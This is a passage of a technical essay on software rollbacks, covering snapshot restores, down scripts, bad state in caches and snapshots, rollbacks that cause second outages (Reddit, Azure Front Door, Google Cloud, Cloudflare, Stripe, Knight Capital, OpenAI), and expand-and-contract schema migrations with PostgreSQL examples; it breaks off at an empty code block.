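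Some systems can be rolled back only by restoring a snapshot. Elasticsearch, a search engine, does not allow any downgrades, even between minor bug-fix releases, because its on-disk format often changes. The Elastic forum thread *Reason for version downgrade not supported* explains that users have to restore a snapshot taken before the upgrade. K3s, a compact version of Kubernetes, also needs a snapshot to return to an earlier minor version.

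### Reddit, 14 March 2023

Reddit's engineers had to restore such a backup during a 314-minute outage. Geek Cookbook's *How a Kubernetes 1.24 upgrade broke Reddit for > 5h* (2023) and Gergely's *Interesting Learnings from Outages (Real-World Engineering Challenges #10)* quote at length from the engineers' own account, *You Broke Reddit: The Pi-Day Outage*.

The team was upgrading a Kubernetes cluster from version 1.23 to 1.24. It ran the oldest part of the site and was one of the most important clusters in the company. The engineers had already tried the upgrade on test clusters and then on less critical production ones. They started just after 19:00 UTC, and everything seemed fine for about two minutes before the whole site stopped. Within three minutes of the failure, engineers were on a call looking for the cause.

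The engineers could look for a fix on the running cluster or restore the backup they had taken before the upgrade. They could not reinstall version 1.23 because Kubernetes automatically changes the structure and content of its stored data during an upgrade, and at the time it had no supported way to reverse this. (Its developers have since begun to add one.) Restoring the backup would certainly mean hours of downtime, and the engineers were afraid of it. They had written the restore procedure years earlier and practiced it often on pilot clusters, but had never used it in production or kept it fully up to date.

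So the engineers first tried to repair the cluster. The logs showed timeouts in calls to a program that checks every change to the cluster against Reddit's policies. They disconnected it, but the site did not recover. After an hour or two without success, they began the restore. The written commands assumed a Kubernetes version that was no longer supported, and they assumed that containers ran on Docker, which Reddit had since replaced. Some commands had changed and others no longer worked, so the engineers rewrote the procedure as they went.

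Reddit's engineers found the cause only after the site was back. Kubernetes used to label the servers that manage a cluster "master". Version 1.20 began replacing this label with "control-plane", and version 1.24 removed the old one, even from existing clusters. Reddit's network setup used the old label to choose its route reflectors, the servers that pass routing information to the others. After the upgrade no server matched, and networking between programs collapsed across the cluster, according to *Lesson in Kubelings*, an iximiuz Labs training exercise on the outage. Only Reddit's largest and oldest clusters still used route reflectors, which probably explains why the earlier upgrades had gone well. The setting was not in any code repository, and the people who had made it had moved on, but one engineer remembered the feature during the investigation.

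The label broke the site, but the automatic data migration kept the engineers from simply reinstalling version 1.23, and would have done so whatever the fault had been. If version 1.23 had been able to run on the upgraded data, they could have reinstalled it within the first few minutes and looked for the cause later. If someone had remembered the route reflectors during the outage, putting the old label back on a few servers might have ended it without a downgrade. The backup was recent, so Reddit lost little data by restoring it, but it did lose time.

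### Whether to write down scripts

Atlas argues that developers should not write down scripts, which reverse schema migrations. In its 2024 article, the writer describes working on projects with thousands of down scripts and never running one on a real environment. Atlas also interviewed engineers across many industries and met one team that routinely used down scripts in production, but that team was unhappy with the results. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from a company that sells an alternative, but the article also gives a practical reason that does not depend on it. Automated deployment systems roll back by installing the previous release, which does not contain the down script because it was built before the script was written.

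Atlas's alternative is a command that plans the reversal when it is run, based on the database's current state. By default, it checks whether the columns and tables it would drop contain data, and if they do, it stops and leaves the decision to a person. On MySQL it reverses one statement at a time and records each step, so that it can resume after a failure. The command can handle migrations that stopped halfway, but it does not recover lost values.

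Prisma's current version has no down scripts. According to Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery*, developers undo a change by adding another migration that restores the earlier schema. If that migration would drop a column, Prisma asks for confirmation while planning it and advises copying the data elsewhere first.

Redgate supports undo scripts, but for a live database it generally prefers a new migration that reverses the last one, because this is simpler and keeps a record of what happened. It finds undo scripts useful on development databases, and for tests that upgrade a database, roll it back and upgrade it again. Sourcegraph uses down scripts at customers' sites. It calls for first checking that every migration between the two versions can be reversed, both in the database and in the code, and then rehearsing the rollback between those versions on a test cluster.

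GitLab, which runs its own service and also ships its software to other organizations, requires its developers to make every migration reversible and describe how they tested this. If the old data cannot be recovered, they write a down script that does nothing, with a comment explaining why, so that the migration tool can still step back past that migration. GitLab rolls forward on its own production database rather than running down scripts, and it tells organizations that run their own copy to undo an upgrade by restoring the backup taken before it. The scripts mostly serve developers who switch between versions of the code on their own machines, where losing the data does no harm.

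For production, GitLab puts changes such as removing unused columns into separate post-deployment migrations, which it calls a point of no return. These used to run as part of ordinary deployments, and according to GitLab's *Announcement*, GitLab could not roll back any release that included one, whatever had caused the incident. Since 2022 they have run on their own schedule. Before a rollback, a command described in GitLab's *Rollback a deployment* checks that the previous release is newer than the last run of these migrations.

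In 2026 GitLab also barred post-deploy migrations from security fixes, except with special approval, according to its *Decouple the post-deploy migration execution from patch releases*. Only 16 of about 1,274 security fixes had contained one, so the rule affects few fixes. One of the 16 erased passwords that had leaked into stored error messages, which a working down script would have restored.

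## Caches, configuration snapshots and other copies of bad state

A migration changes data in one database, but a large service usually keeps copies of that data elsewhere. Databases replicate each write to other regions, servers cache what they have recently read, and recovery systems take snapshots. These mechanisms copy bad values as well as good ones, and correcting the original does not correct every copy.

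Suppose a team saves a wrong tax rate at 12:00. Within seconds the database copies it to replicas in other regions. Application servers read the rate and cache it for an hour, and at 12:30 a scheduled job includes it in a snapshot of the settings. The team corrects the rate at 12:40. The replicas receive the correction within seconds, but a server that cached the wrong rate at 12:39 keeps using it until 13:39. The snapshot holds the wrong rate until someone deletes the snapshot, and if operators restore it next month, the error comes back.

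### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

A bad snapshot does the most harm because operators rely on it when other defenses have failed. Microsoft was in that position on 29 October, when Azure Front Door failed worldwide, 20 days after the portal outages.

Front Door applies each customer's settings at more than 200 edge sites. Its control plane translates a customer's change into internal metadata, which is loaded by its data plane, the servers that handle the traffic. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that Microsoft rolls out new versions of Front Door's own software over two to three weeks, and holds daily updates of security data for more than 12 hours. Customers expect their own settings to take effect quickly, so those changes went worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes. A protection system released each change in stages, about a minute apart, and continued only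 if the servers stayed healthy. After a successful rollout, it updated a snapshot called the last known good, which it used for automatic rollbacks.

The following times come from Microsoft's incident review, which Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025) reproduces in full.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | A sequence of customer changes produces incompatible metadata |
| 15:36 | Servers in a pre-production stage load it |
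| 15:39 | Most edge sites have it, and the last known good snapshot now includes it |
| 15:41 | Servers begin to crash, starting in pre-production |
| 15:43 | The protection system stops all configuration changes |
| 15:45 | The crashes have reached edge sites worldwide |
| 17:10 | Engineers start removing the bad metadata from the snapshot by hand |
| 17:50 | The edited snapshot is available at every edge site |
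| 00:05 | Service is back to normal |

The customers' changes were valid, but two different versions of the control plane processed them and together produced metadata that triggered a dormant bug in the data plane. Microsoft had not tested every feature across control-plane versions. The same gap in testing lets format incompatibilities into releases.

The bug passed every health check because of the order in which each server handled a new configuration:

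1. A master process, which manages the other processes on the server, loaded the configuration.
2. Worker processes, which serve the traffic, switched to it.
3. The server sent the rollout system a positive signal.
4. Once no worker needed the old configuration, the master freed its memory in the background.

The crash came in step 4, about five minutes after loading, because of an error in how the master counted which data was still in use. By then the rollout system had already received its positive signal. The pre-production servers crashed first, so a slower rollout could have caught the fault there, but this one reached most edge sites in three minutes.

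Engineers did not roll back automatically to the latest snapshot because it contained the metadata that was causing the crashes. They also decided against older snapshots to keep the system stable, according to the review, which does not elaborate. An older snapshot would also have undone valid changes customers had made since. The engineers therefore edited the latest snapshot, starting almost an hour and a half after the first crash.

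The snapshot had kept bad data. Distributing an edited version took ten minutes, but the servers took hours to load it. When a master process crashed, it took down every worker on the server, and the server then had to reload the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers. Each server keeps a local cache of translated settings for this purpose, and with that cache a restart takes about an hour. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 29 October a defect in the recovery process invalidated the cache, although most of its data was good. The servers had to fetch and translate everything again, which took about 4.5 hours.

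Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. It fixed both defects and made servers finish processing a configuration before the rollout can advance, so a fault should appear within ten seconds at each stage. It also added stages and lengthened the waits between them. A global rollout then took about 45 minutes, but Microsoft had cut that to about 20 by March 2026.

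Each server now also has an isolated process, known inside Microsoft as the Food Taster, that loads every new configuration first. The master and the workers load it only if the Food Taster succeeds. If the master crashes anyway, the workers continue with the configuration they have. In a January 2026 drill, engineers deliberately supplied a faulty configuration. The Food Taster crashed as intended, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customer traffic was unaffected.

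Microsoft had finished all of this by March 2026 but was still working on faster recovery. A crash no longer empties the local cache, and if a customer's entry is faulty, only that entry is removed. Even with the cache intact, a full restart took about an hour, mostly because servers loaded nearly every customer's settings before serving anyone. Under a change planned for April 2026, each server would first load settings for the customers that are usually busy at its site, and load the others when their requests arrive. Microsoft expected this to cut recovery to less than ten minutes. A further change, scheduled for June 2026, would divide the data plane into small cells so that one customer's configuration cannot affect the rest.

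### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Front Door sent its bad metadata through stages that were too short, but Google had no stages at all for the data that brought down its cloud services four months earlier. The program involved, Service Control, checks each request to Google's cloud interfaces against quotas and other policies. According to Google's full report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added a new quota check on 29 May and released it region by region. The faulty code never ran during the rollout because it needed a new kind of policy to trigger it, and no such policy existed yet.

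Two weeks later, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google (2025) attributed this to an automated quota update. The database copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blank fields. Releasing the code in stages did not prevent this, because the policy reached every region at once.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new check came with a "red button", a switch that turned off the code that read the policy, so they did not have to track down each copy of the policy. They had used the switch everywhere within 40 minutes, and smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, the restarting instances of Service Control all read the policy table at the same time and overloaded its database. They retried without random delays, which would have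 spread out the load. Engineers had to limit the restarts and send traffic to other databases, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google promised to replicate such data in stages, with time between stages to detect faults, even where the business wants the data everywhere immediately. Quota changes would then take longer to apply, as new settings now do for Front Door's customers.

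### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

Google's switch ended the crashes because the good policies were still in the database. A fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, deleted good data, and stopping the fault did not restore the data.

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of IP addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare advertises to other networks so that traffic for those addresses reaches its servers. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated task for removing prefixes that customers no longer wanted on Cloudflare. The task asked a database for the prefixes awaiting deletion, but sent the name of that filter without a value. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every prefix. The task then began deleting them, along with the settings that tied each one to a Cloudflare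 service, and the deletions took effect across the network immediately.

An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes. By then Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of those that customers had brought. Ending the task prevented further deletions but restored none of these. What restored them depended on how much the task had deleted:

- Where it had only withdrawn the prefix, customers could advertise it again from Cloudflare's dashboard, and Cloudflare itself restored about 800 at around 20:20 UTC.
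- About 300 prefixes had also lost their service settings, so the dashboard could not bring them back. Engineers had to send a new configuration to every machine on the network, which took from 21:08 to 23:03.

Laravel (2026), a Cloudflare customer whose hosting service Laravel Cloud went offline, tried to advertise its prefixes again at about 19:40 and found the option unavailable. It regained full connectivity at 21:57, after an outage of about three and a quarter hours. By Cloudflare's timeline, the whole outage lasted 5 hours and 7 minutes, although Tuber and Trumic put the total at 6 hours and 7 minutes.

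Cloudflare kept its customers' settings and the state its servers acted on in the same database, so restoring the servers' state meant working from snapshots of that database. Its engineers were already building a system to save the state separately and release each version in stages. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that this system was not ready when they needed it. The faulty task was part of the same reliability program, which aimed to replace risky manual work.

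With separate snapshots, Cloudflare plans to return one customer or all of them to a working version almost instantly. Customers would be unable to change their settings while it repaired the database, but their traffic would continue. It also plans to automatically stop changes that withdraw or delete too many prefixes too quickly. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the program was complete, but the company defined completion as finishing the work that would have prevented two earlier outages, in November and December 2025, so the announcement is weak evidence that the February repairs are in place.

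### Cold caches

Clearing a cache removes any bad copies in it, but it can also cause an outage. On 29 September 2026, customers of the Azure OpenAI Service had intermittent errors in the Sweden Central region for almost six hours, although no bad data was involved. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), engineers began a planned deployment of an internal service at 09:38 UTC, during the region's peak hours. The deployment cleared the caches where the service kept customers' account information. Two defects in how the service read its caches increased the load on a shared backend by sending most lookups straight to it. By about 10:00, the backend was receiving some 20 times its normal traffic.

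If caches answer a share h of R requests per second, the backend handles the remaining (1 − h)R. With 10,000 requests per second and h = 0.95, the backend handles 500. When the caches are empty, it handles all 10,000, or 20 times as many. The increase is larger for a more effective cache, and would be 100 times at h = 0.99. These numbers are only an illustration, since Microsoft gives no figure for h and the two defects also contributed.

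The backend's caching layer reached full capacity and slowed down, so each connection stayed open longer. Client retries added more until the machines ran out of network connections. An automatic health check restarted any copy of the backend that could not connect to the database, although the database was healthy. Each restart left fewer copies to carry the load, so more of them failed, which kept the backend from recovering.

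Engineers added copies and computing power without success. At 15:40 they changed the health check so that it no longer depended on a remote connection, and service recovered within 18 minutes. They did not link the surge to the deployment until 16:30, after the outage.

A rollback can begin in the same condition because it replaces the running processes, so any cache they hold in memory starts empty. Operators also tend to restart servers faster during an incident than in a normal update, which leaves fewer servers with full caches to carry the load. Rolling back Microsoft's Sweden Central deployment by the same procedure would presumably have cleared the caches a second time.

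Caches that outlive the process, on disk or on separate servers, avoid the surge but may contain entries that the faulty release wrote. The operator then has to choose between keeping suspect data and sending the full load to the backend. Storing each version's entries under different names prevents the old version from reading the new one's. If the old version's entries have expired by the time of the rollback, however, its cache is effectively empty. Restarting a few servers at a time is slower but gives each group time to fill its cache while the others take most of the traffic.

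### State on users' devices

Operators can clear a cache on their own servers, but they cannot reach data that a web application has saved in its users' browsers. Qiu (2026), in *The Hidden Compatibility Problem in Frontend Deployments*, gives the example of a project board that shows only the tasks of selected colleagues. The application keeps the selection in localStorage, browser storage that persists after the user closes the page. The first version saves the selected colleagues' ID numbers as plain text, such as 2,3. A later version lets users choose whether to match any or all of them, so it saves a JSON record instead.

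Qiu shows that the new version crashes when it tries to read 2,3 as JSON. It would not crash for a user who had selected only one colleague, because that user has just 2 in storage, which is valid JSON. The new code reads it without an error, but the result is not a list of colleagues.

After a rollback, the old code reads the JSON record, splits the text at each comma and converts the pieces to numbers. The record for colleagues 2 and 3 contains two commas, so it yields three pieces, none of which is a valid number. The code raises no error at this point, but it now filters for three people who do not exist, and the user probably sees an empty board. In other applications the old code might crash.

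The servers' error rates may look normal because the failure happens in the browser. The damaged value remains until the user changes the selection or clears the browser's data. Users who still have a page open from before the rollback keep running the withdrawn version, which can save more records in the new format until they reload. Operators cannot run a repair script across these browsers, so they have to include the repair in a new version of the page, which reaches each user only on the next visit. The team could have avoided the problem by saving the new record under a different name and leaving the old one in place, though after a rollback the old version would ignore any selection made in the new one.

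### When to trust a recovery snapshot

Front Door's snapshot counted as good because a rollout had just succeeded, but nobody had yet seen servers run on it for longer than a few minutes. A recovery snapshot is more trustworthy if it replaces the previous one only after a delay, and if operators keep several generations and have practiced restoring it.

The wait and the number of generations can make up for each other. Let L be the time between the arrival of bad data and the moment when a person or an alarm stops the replacement of snapshots. Let p be how long each snapshot waits before operators treat it as good, T the interval between snapshots, and k the number kept. At least one clean snapshot is sure to remain if

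L < p + (k − 1)T.

With hourly snapshots, three kept and no wait, the right-hand side is two hours, so a fault that stays hidden for five hours can get into all three snapshots. A 24-hour wait would keep it out of them. On 29 October, L was about eight minutes (15:35 to 15:43), and the bad metadata was in the snapshot after four minutes.

With a longer wait, the snapshot lacks more of the recent changes. For example, a customer who blocked an attacker an hour before the incident would lose the block after a restore. Microsoft accepts a long wait for some of its own critical services, such as the Azure Portal. It moved them to a separate fleet, which runs on a day-old configuration according to Tiwari and colleagues.

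Older snapshots help only if operators are willing to use them. Microsoft had earlier snapshots on 29 October but did not use them. It can now restore any of them with one click. Cloudflare's plan to restore customers individually would also make returning to an old version less disruptive, since other customers would keep their recent changes.

Engineers need to practice restores because the restore process can have its own faults. Reddit's engineers had to rewrite an outdated procedure during their 2023 outage, and the defect that emptied Front Door's local caches lengthened a restart from about an hour to 4.5 hours. According to Tiwari and colleagues, Microsoft has run regular drills since late 2025 in which engineers crash master processes and simulate failures in several regions at once. In February 2026 they simulated the complete loss of Front Door, and critical Azure services switched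 to their alternatives without interrupting traffic.

On 30 September 2026, the day after the Sweden Central outage, some Azure network gateways recovered from an overload in production by restoring saved configuration. Paused updates to a large number of gateways had resumed within a short period, and the restarting gateways overloaded the control plane that supplies their configuration. Some gateways that link customers' own networks to Azure lost their connections. Microsoft reports that after about 30 minutes of failed requests, these gateways loaded the last known good configuration from their own storage and reconnected without help from engineers. The snapshots were sound because the fault lay in the control plane's capacity, and the gateways could reach them because each had its own copy. Other Azure networking services continued to have trouble until 02:15 the next morning, when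 engineers finished rolling back an earlier change that had slowed the control plane.

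## Rollbacks that cause a second outage

A rollback ended the Azure networking trouble on 1 October 2026, but a rollback is also a change to a running system and can cause its own outage. Since operators replaced the old version, colleagues may have changed the configuration, users may have saved new data, neighboring services may have moved to new releases, and requests may use options that did not exist before. The old version has never run in production with this combination of changes. According to Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, a blog post about an outage at the payments company Stripe, operators can never truly return a distributed system to an earlier state, and they easily forget this because rollbacks usually work.

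The risk grows with the age of the version being restored. If each change to the surrounding system has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking the old version, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n changes breaks it is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. If a release went out this morning and two changes have followed it, the chance is about 1 percent. After three months and 130 changes, it is about 48 percent.

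These rates are invented, but the difference matters for a common piece of advice. *The fix-forward trap* (Chapman, 2026) tells incident responders to stop the harm to users before they look for the cause. If an outage began shortly after a deployment, rolling back the deployment usually restores service even if nobody has found the bug. Stripe's engineers, by contrast, rolled back a three-month-old upgrade after service had recovered.

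### Stripe, 10 July 2019

Stripe divides its data among database clusters, and each cluster into shards. Several servers, called nodes, hold copies of each shard. One node, the primary, accepts writes, and if it fails, the others elect a replacement.

Three months before the outage, Stripe upgraded its databases to a new minor version. Engineers tested it and installed it on the less critical clusters first. It ran without trouble and replaced failed primaries many times, but it had a fault that appeared only when several nodes of a shard had stalled. On 10 July two nodes stalled, for reasons Stripe had not found when it published its analysis. They stopped reporting how far they lagged behind the primary but still passed their health checks.

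The times below come from Stripe's analysis, as Surfing Complexity quotes it and Packt Hub summarizes it.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:35 | The primary of one shard fails, and the other nodes cannot elect a new one |
| 16:50 | Engineers identify the failed election |
| 17:00 | They restart every node in the cluster, and an election succeeds |
| 17:02 | Stripe's payment interface recovers |
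| 20:13 | Engineers find the code that probably caused the fault |
| 20:42 | They return the election protocol to its earlier version |
| 21:14 | The cluster runs short of processor time, and the payment interface fails again |
| 22:47 | Service recovers |

The engineers reverted every shard in the cluster, which took four minutes. The old version then interacted badly with a recent change to the shards' configuration and used up their processor time. Stripe did not publish what the change was, but it presumably came after the upgrade, so the old version would never have run with it.

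The symptoms looked like those of the first outage, so the engineers repeated the steps that had ended it. They found the real cause only after they noticed the processor shortage. They then changed the configuration and let traffic return gradually. The second outage lasted 93 minutes, more than three times as long as the first. Verhage (2019) reported in *Stripe Outage Smacked Businesses for Two Hours* that some businesses could not accept orders while Stripe was down.

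Surfing Complexity does not fault the engineers, and its writer would have made the same choice. They had found a probable fault in a critical database that could have struck again at any time. But service had been normal for more than three and a half hours, so they could have tried the old version on one shard first. Given how long the two outages lasted, reverting everywhere at once was better only if 27a > 93q, where a is the chance that the first fault would return during such a trial and q is the chance that an untested reversion would fail. This means that a had to be at least about three and a half times q.

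Stripe's engineers could not have known that the second outage would last 93 minutes, and the chance of the original fault recurring was hard to estimate because they did not know why the nodes had stalled. But the fault had surfaced once in three months, and they now had a restart procedure that worked. Rolling back was easier to justify than doing it on every shard within four minutes, when the original upgrade had moved through the clusters in stages. Several engineers had reviewed the plan, but Stripe had no quick way to test it fully. According to Packt Hub, the company later promised procedures and tools to make rapid configuration changes safer during an incident.

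### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

At Knight Capital, a US brokerage, the old code failed because the incoming requests had changed, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg again.

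In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes/no setting, that had activated Power Peg. Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

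On 1 August, orders for the program began to arrive with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled and kept sending new ones.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and in one attempt to fix it they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that were working. This restored the old code, including Power Peg. Orders still arrived with the flag set, so those servers began to malfunction like the eighth. The old code had been harmless before the deployment, presumably because no orders carried the flag.

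In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The SEC puts Knight's loss at "over $460 million". If the router spread orders evenly, the rollback raised the proportion of flagged orders that went wrong from one in eight to all of them. The SEC does not give the time of the rollback, so how much of the damage it caused is unknown.

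Staff did not act on 97 emails that an internal system had sent from about 8:01 that morning, which mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. Knight's risk monitor showed a large position building up, but the account that held it also received trades from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from.

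The SEC criticized Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses from growing even if no one knew which server or code was at fault. The rollback could help only if the old code could safely handle that morning's orders.

### OpenAI, 25 July 2026

A rollback can also succeed and later be undone. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI deployed a configuration update that changed how its systems routed requests. According to OpenAI (2026), the new routing was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use. The service could not retrieve essential user data, so logins and other functions failed for some users of ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's API. The errors began at about 1:59 a.m. Pacific time, and engineers rolled back the configuration, which ended them by about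 2:50.

At about 4:24 the errors came back. A bug had kept the deployment system from properly blocking the faulty configuration, and an automated deployment applied it again. Engineers repeated the rollback, this time blocking the configuration correctly, and all services had recovered by about 4:58.

The earlier configuration worked both times. The first rollback did not last because it changed what was running but not what the automation would install next. Blocking the faulty configuration is easy to get wrong because an ineffective block has no visible effect until the next automated deployment. Users had 94 minutes of normal service between the two outages. Engineers can check a block by trying to deploy the blocked configuration to a single test server and confirming that the system refuses.

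Other automatic systems can also disrupt a recovery. In another outage that July, a network provider's maintenance cut connections between some OpenAI services and the systems they depended on. Engineers moved traffic away from the affected region, and the provider rolled back the maintenance change. According to OpenAI, a second period of errors came when the provider's automated defenses against floods of hostile traffic switched on in more regions and dropped traffic. OpenAI does not attribute this to the rollback.

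### When the record and the running version disagree

A deployment system can also record a rollback that did not happen. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that upgrades a robot arm's capabilities, such as grasping, one at a time. The system keeps a table of the version in use for each capability and a separate log of deployments. During the canary stage, the table already lists the new version, but the log has no final entry for it.

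In the first of the two cases, the program that measures the canary's success rate crashes because another module has begun to write timestamps without a time zone. The system logs the deployment as failed, but the new version stays in the table and keeps running. In the second case, the system does try to roll back, but the rollback function crashes because another upgrade has changed the table in the meantime. The log shows "rolled back" while the new version is still live.

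Both cases can happen because the system changes the table and writes the log in separate steps, and an error can occur between them. Qin and colleagues accept that a half-deployed website can usually keep serving users while its operators decide what to do. A robot arm in that state may make a dangerous movement. The data it records in the meantime may also carry the wrong version number, which misleads anyone who later investigates.

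They propose a fixed order of steps:

1. Before the new version goes live, the system saves the old table entry, prepares a function that restores it, and sets a deadline for the canary stage.
2. If anything fails during that stage, or the deadline passes, the system runs the function.
3. Only then does it write the final log entry. The entry is "rolled back" if the function finished without an error, and "failed" if it did not, with both errors attached.

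They call the rule audit-first because the log is taken as correct when it disagrees with the table, even though the system writes the log last.

To test it, they deliberately caused errors at 12 points in the process, 50 times each, with and without the rule. Without the rule, the system logged a failure but did not attempt a rollback. The table shows how often the log matched the running version.

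| Where the error occurred | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the canary | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| In the rollback function | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Writing the deployment record | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The overall result, 600 matches against 200, is less impressive than it looks because, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, the version without the rule left out the rollback and so had to fail in the first and third rows. The trials show that their code followed the rule every time, but they don't measure how often such errors happen in practice.

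A match also does not mean that the rollback succeeded. In the second row, the new version kept running in all 400 trials, and the log entry "failed" was accurate. With the rule in place, the operator could also see from the entry that the rollback itself had crashed. In the third row, one of the four errors occurred while the system was recording a successful canary, so the rule made the system withdraw a working release that it could not log. That may be right for a robot, but it would be a serious drawback for most websites.

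The trials ran in a single process and used only errors that the program could catch. If the operating system kills the process after the table changes but before the final log entry is written, someone has to sort out the difference by hand. Qin and colleagues suggest fixing this with a journal on disk that the system would read after a restart.

Operators of other systems can run a simpler check by querying every server for its running version and comparing the results with the deployment record. At Knight, this would have revealed before the market opened that the eighth server was still running old code.

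### Rehearsal and the order of reversal

Most of the people in these incidents acted reasonably on what they knew. Stripe's engineers went back to a version that had worked, and Knight's staff removed code that was only days old, as Chapman's advice would suggest. They did not know that a configuration change or a reused flag had made the old version unsafe, and they had little time to find out. Teams can find such problems earlier by rehearsing rollbacks.

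A useful rehearsal runs the old version with today's configuration, data and requests, as Amazon does in some form for its DynamoDB database. Testing the old version under its original conditions would have missed the problem at both Stripe and Knight. Rehearsals can still miss rare faults, such as the one in Stripe's upgrade, which passed its tests and a staged rollout because the fault appeared only when two nodes stalled. But the version Stripe rolled back to failed within about half an hour and, as far as Stripe has reported, without any unusual trigger, so a trial on one shard would probably have exposed the problem.

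Teams can also check each change against the version they might roll back to. OpenAI plans to validate configuration changes against the service versions that must support them. If those checks cover only the running version, they would miss a change like Stripe's, which worked with the new database version and failed only with the old one. The checks have to include the rollback target for as long as operators may want to roll back to it.

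The order of the steps matters too. A rollback reverses the order of Amazon's two-phase deployment, in which readers change before writers:

1. The writers go back to the old format.
2. Operators wait until no data in the new format remains, or convert it.
3. The readers go back to the old version.

At every step, the readers can handle any data they may still receive. If the readers are rolled back first, they receive data that they cannot read or, as at Knight, that they misinterpret. Knight's first step would have been to stop setting the flag on new orders, which would have protected all eight servers from further flagged orders without any code change. Power Peg would probably have kept trading on the orders it already had, so staff would still have needed to stop the eighth server. They could have safely removed the new code once the other servers had finished their flagged orders.

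The same reasoning applies to configuration. If a setting depends on the new version, operators have to change the setting before they bring back the old version. Undoing the most recent changes first is generally safest, but after three months this would mean undoing many good changes along with the bad one. Finding the few changes that depend on the new version is more practical, and it is easier if engineers noted the dependency when they made the change.

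Working out a safe order by hand also takes time. According to Stripe, an engineer repairing a damaged database shard spent about 15 minutes ordering the operations and up to three hours running them, and this happened hundreds of times a year. Stripe now has software that plans and carries out these repairs.

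## Expand and contract: changing a schema in steps that can be undone

According to AWS, engineers can usually split a change that is unsafe to roll back into two changes that are each safe. For databases, the usual way to do this is expand and contract. A team adds a new structure beside the old one, moves all data and code to it, and then removes the old one. The old structure stays up to date for most of the process, so the old code keeps working and the team doesn't have to rely on a down script, which cannot recover values that a migration has overwritten.

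### Splitting a name column

Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) describes a common case. A table of users has a single Name column, and the application now needs FirstName and LastName. The team cannot change the table and every server at the same time, so it moves from version A of the application to version D through two temporary versions.

| Version | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Name | Name |
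| B | Name | All three columns |
| C | FirstName, LastName | All three columns |
| D | FirstName, LastName | FirstName, LastName |

The whole change takes seven steps, shown here in the SQL dialect of PostgreSQL. In step 1, the team adds the new columns:

```sql
ALTER TABLE Users
  ADD COLUMN FirstName text,
  ADD COLUMN LastName text;
```

Version A ignores these columns when it adds users, so the columns have to accept empty values. GitLab's *Backwards compatibility across updates* describes an incident in which developers added a required column without a default value. The canary servers ran the new code and passed their tests, but the production servers still ran the old code and could no longer save new entries.

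In step 2, the team deploys version B, which asks users for their first and last names separately and joins them to make Name. It writes all three columns in one statement, so that they change together:

```sql
UPDATE Users
SET FirstName = 'Ana', LastName = 'Ruiz', Name = 'Ana Ruiz'
WHERE Id = 42;
```

This is the dual write. Versions A and B both read Name, so they can run side by side. The code is simple but easy to get wrong. The sample in Microsoft's article builds Name from the user's first and last names before updating them, so Name would keep the previous value.

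Step 3 is the backfill, which fills the new columns for existing users:

```sql
UPDATE Users
SET FirstName = split_part(Name, ' ', 1),
    LastName  = substr(Name, strpos(Name || ' ', ' ') + 1)
WHERE Id BETWEEN 1 AND 1000
  AND concat_ws(' ', FirstName, NULLIF(LastName, '')) <> Name;
```

The team repeats this for each following thousand users, because one huge update would lock many rows and slow down normal traffic. The updates have to wait until every server runs version B, because a server still on version A changes only Name and leaves the new columns outdated. The last line of the statement finds every row whose two parts do not join up to Name, which includes outdated rows as well as empty ones. Microsoft's sample looks only for empty columns, so it would miss the outdated rows. It also repeats until no empty columns remain, so it would never finish if a user had no Name.

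In step 4, the team compares the two structures, and the count should be zero:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM Users
WHERE concat_ws(' ', FirstName, NULLIF(LastName, '')) <> Name;
```

Keleher, in *Backfills should fail in minutes, not days*, also recommends comparing reads in production. The application runs each query against both structures, returns the old structure's result to the user and logs any difference. This puts real traffic on the new structure before anyone depends on it, which exposes problems such as missing indexes. If the structures are in separate databases, a short delay between them produces false differences, so Keleher retries a mismatch before logging it but allows only a few retries per minute. For large tables, Keleher advises converting a subset first, because a mistake found after several days of backfilling means starting again.

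In step 5, version C starts reading the new columns:

```sql
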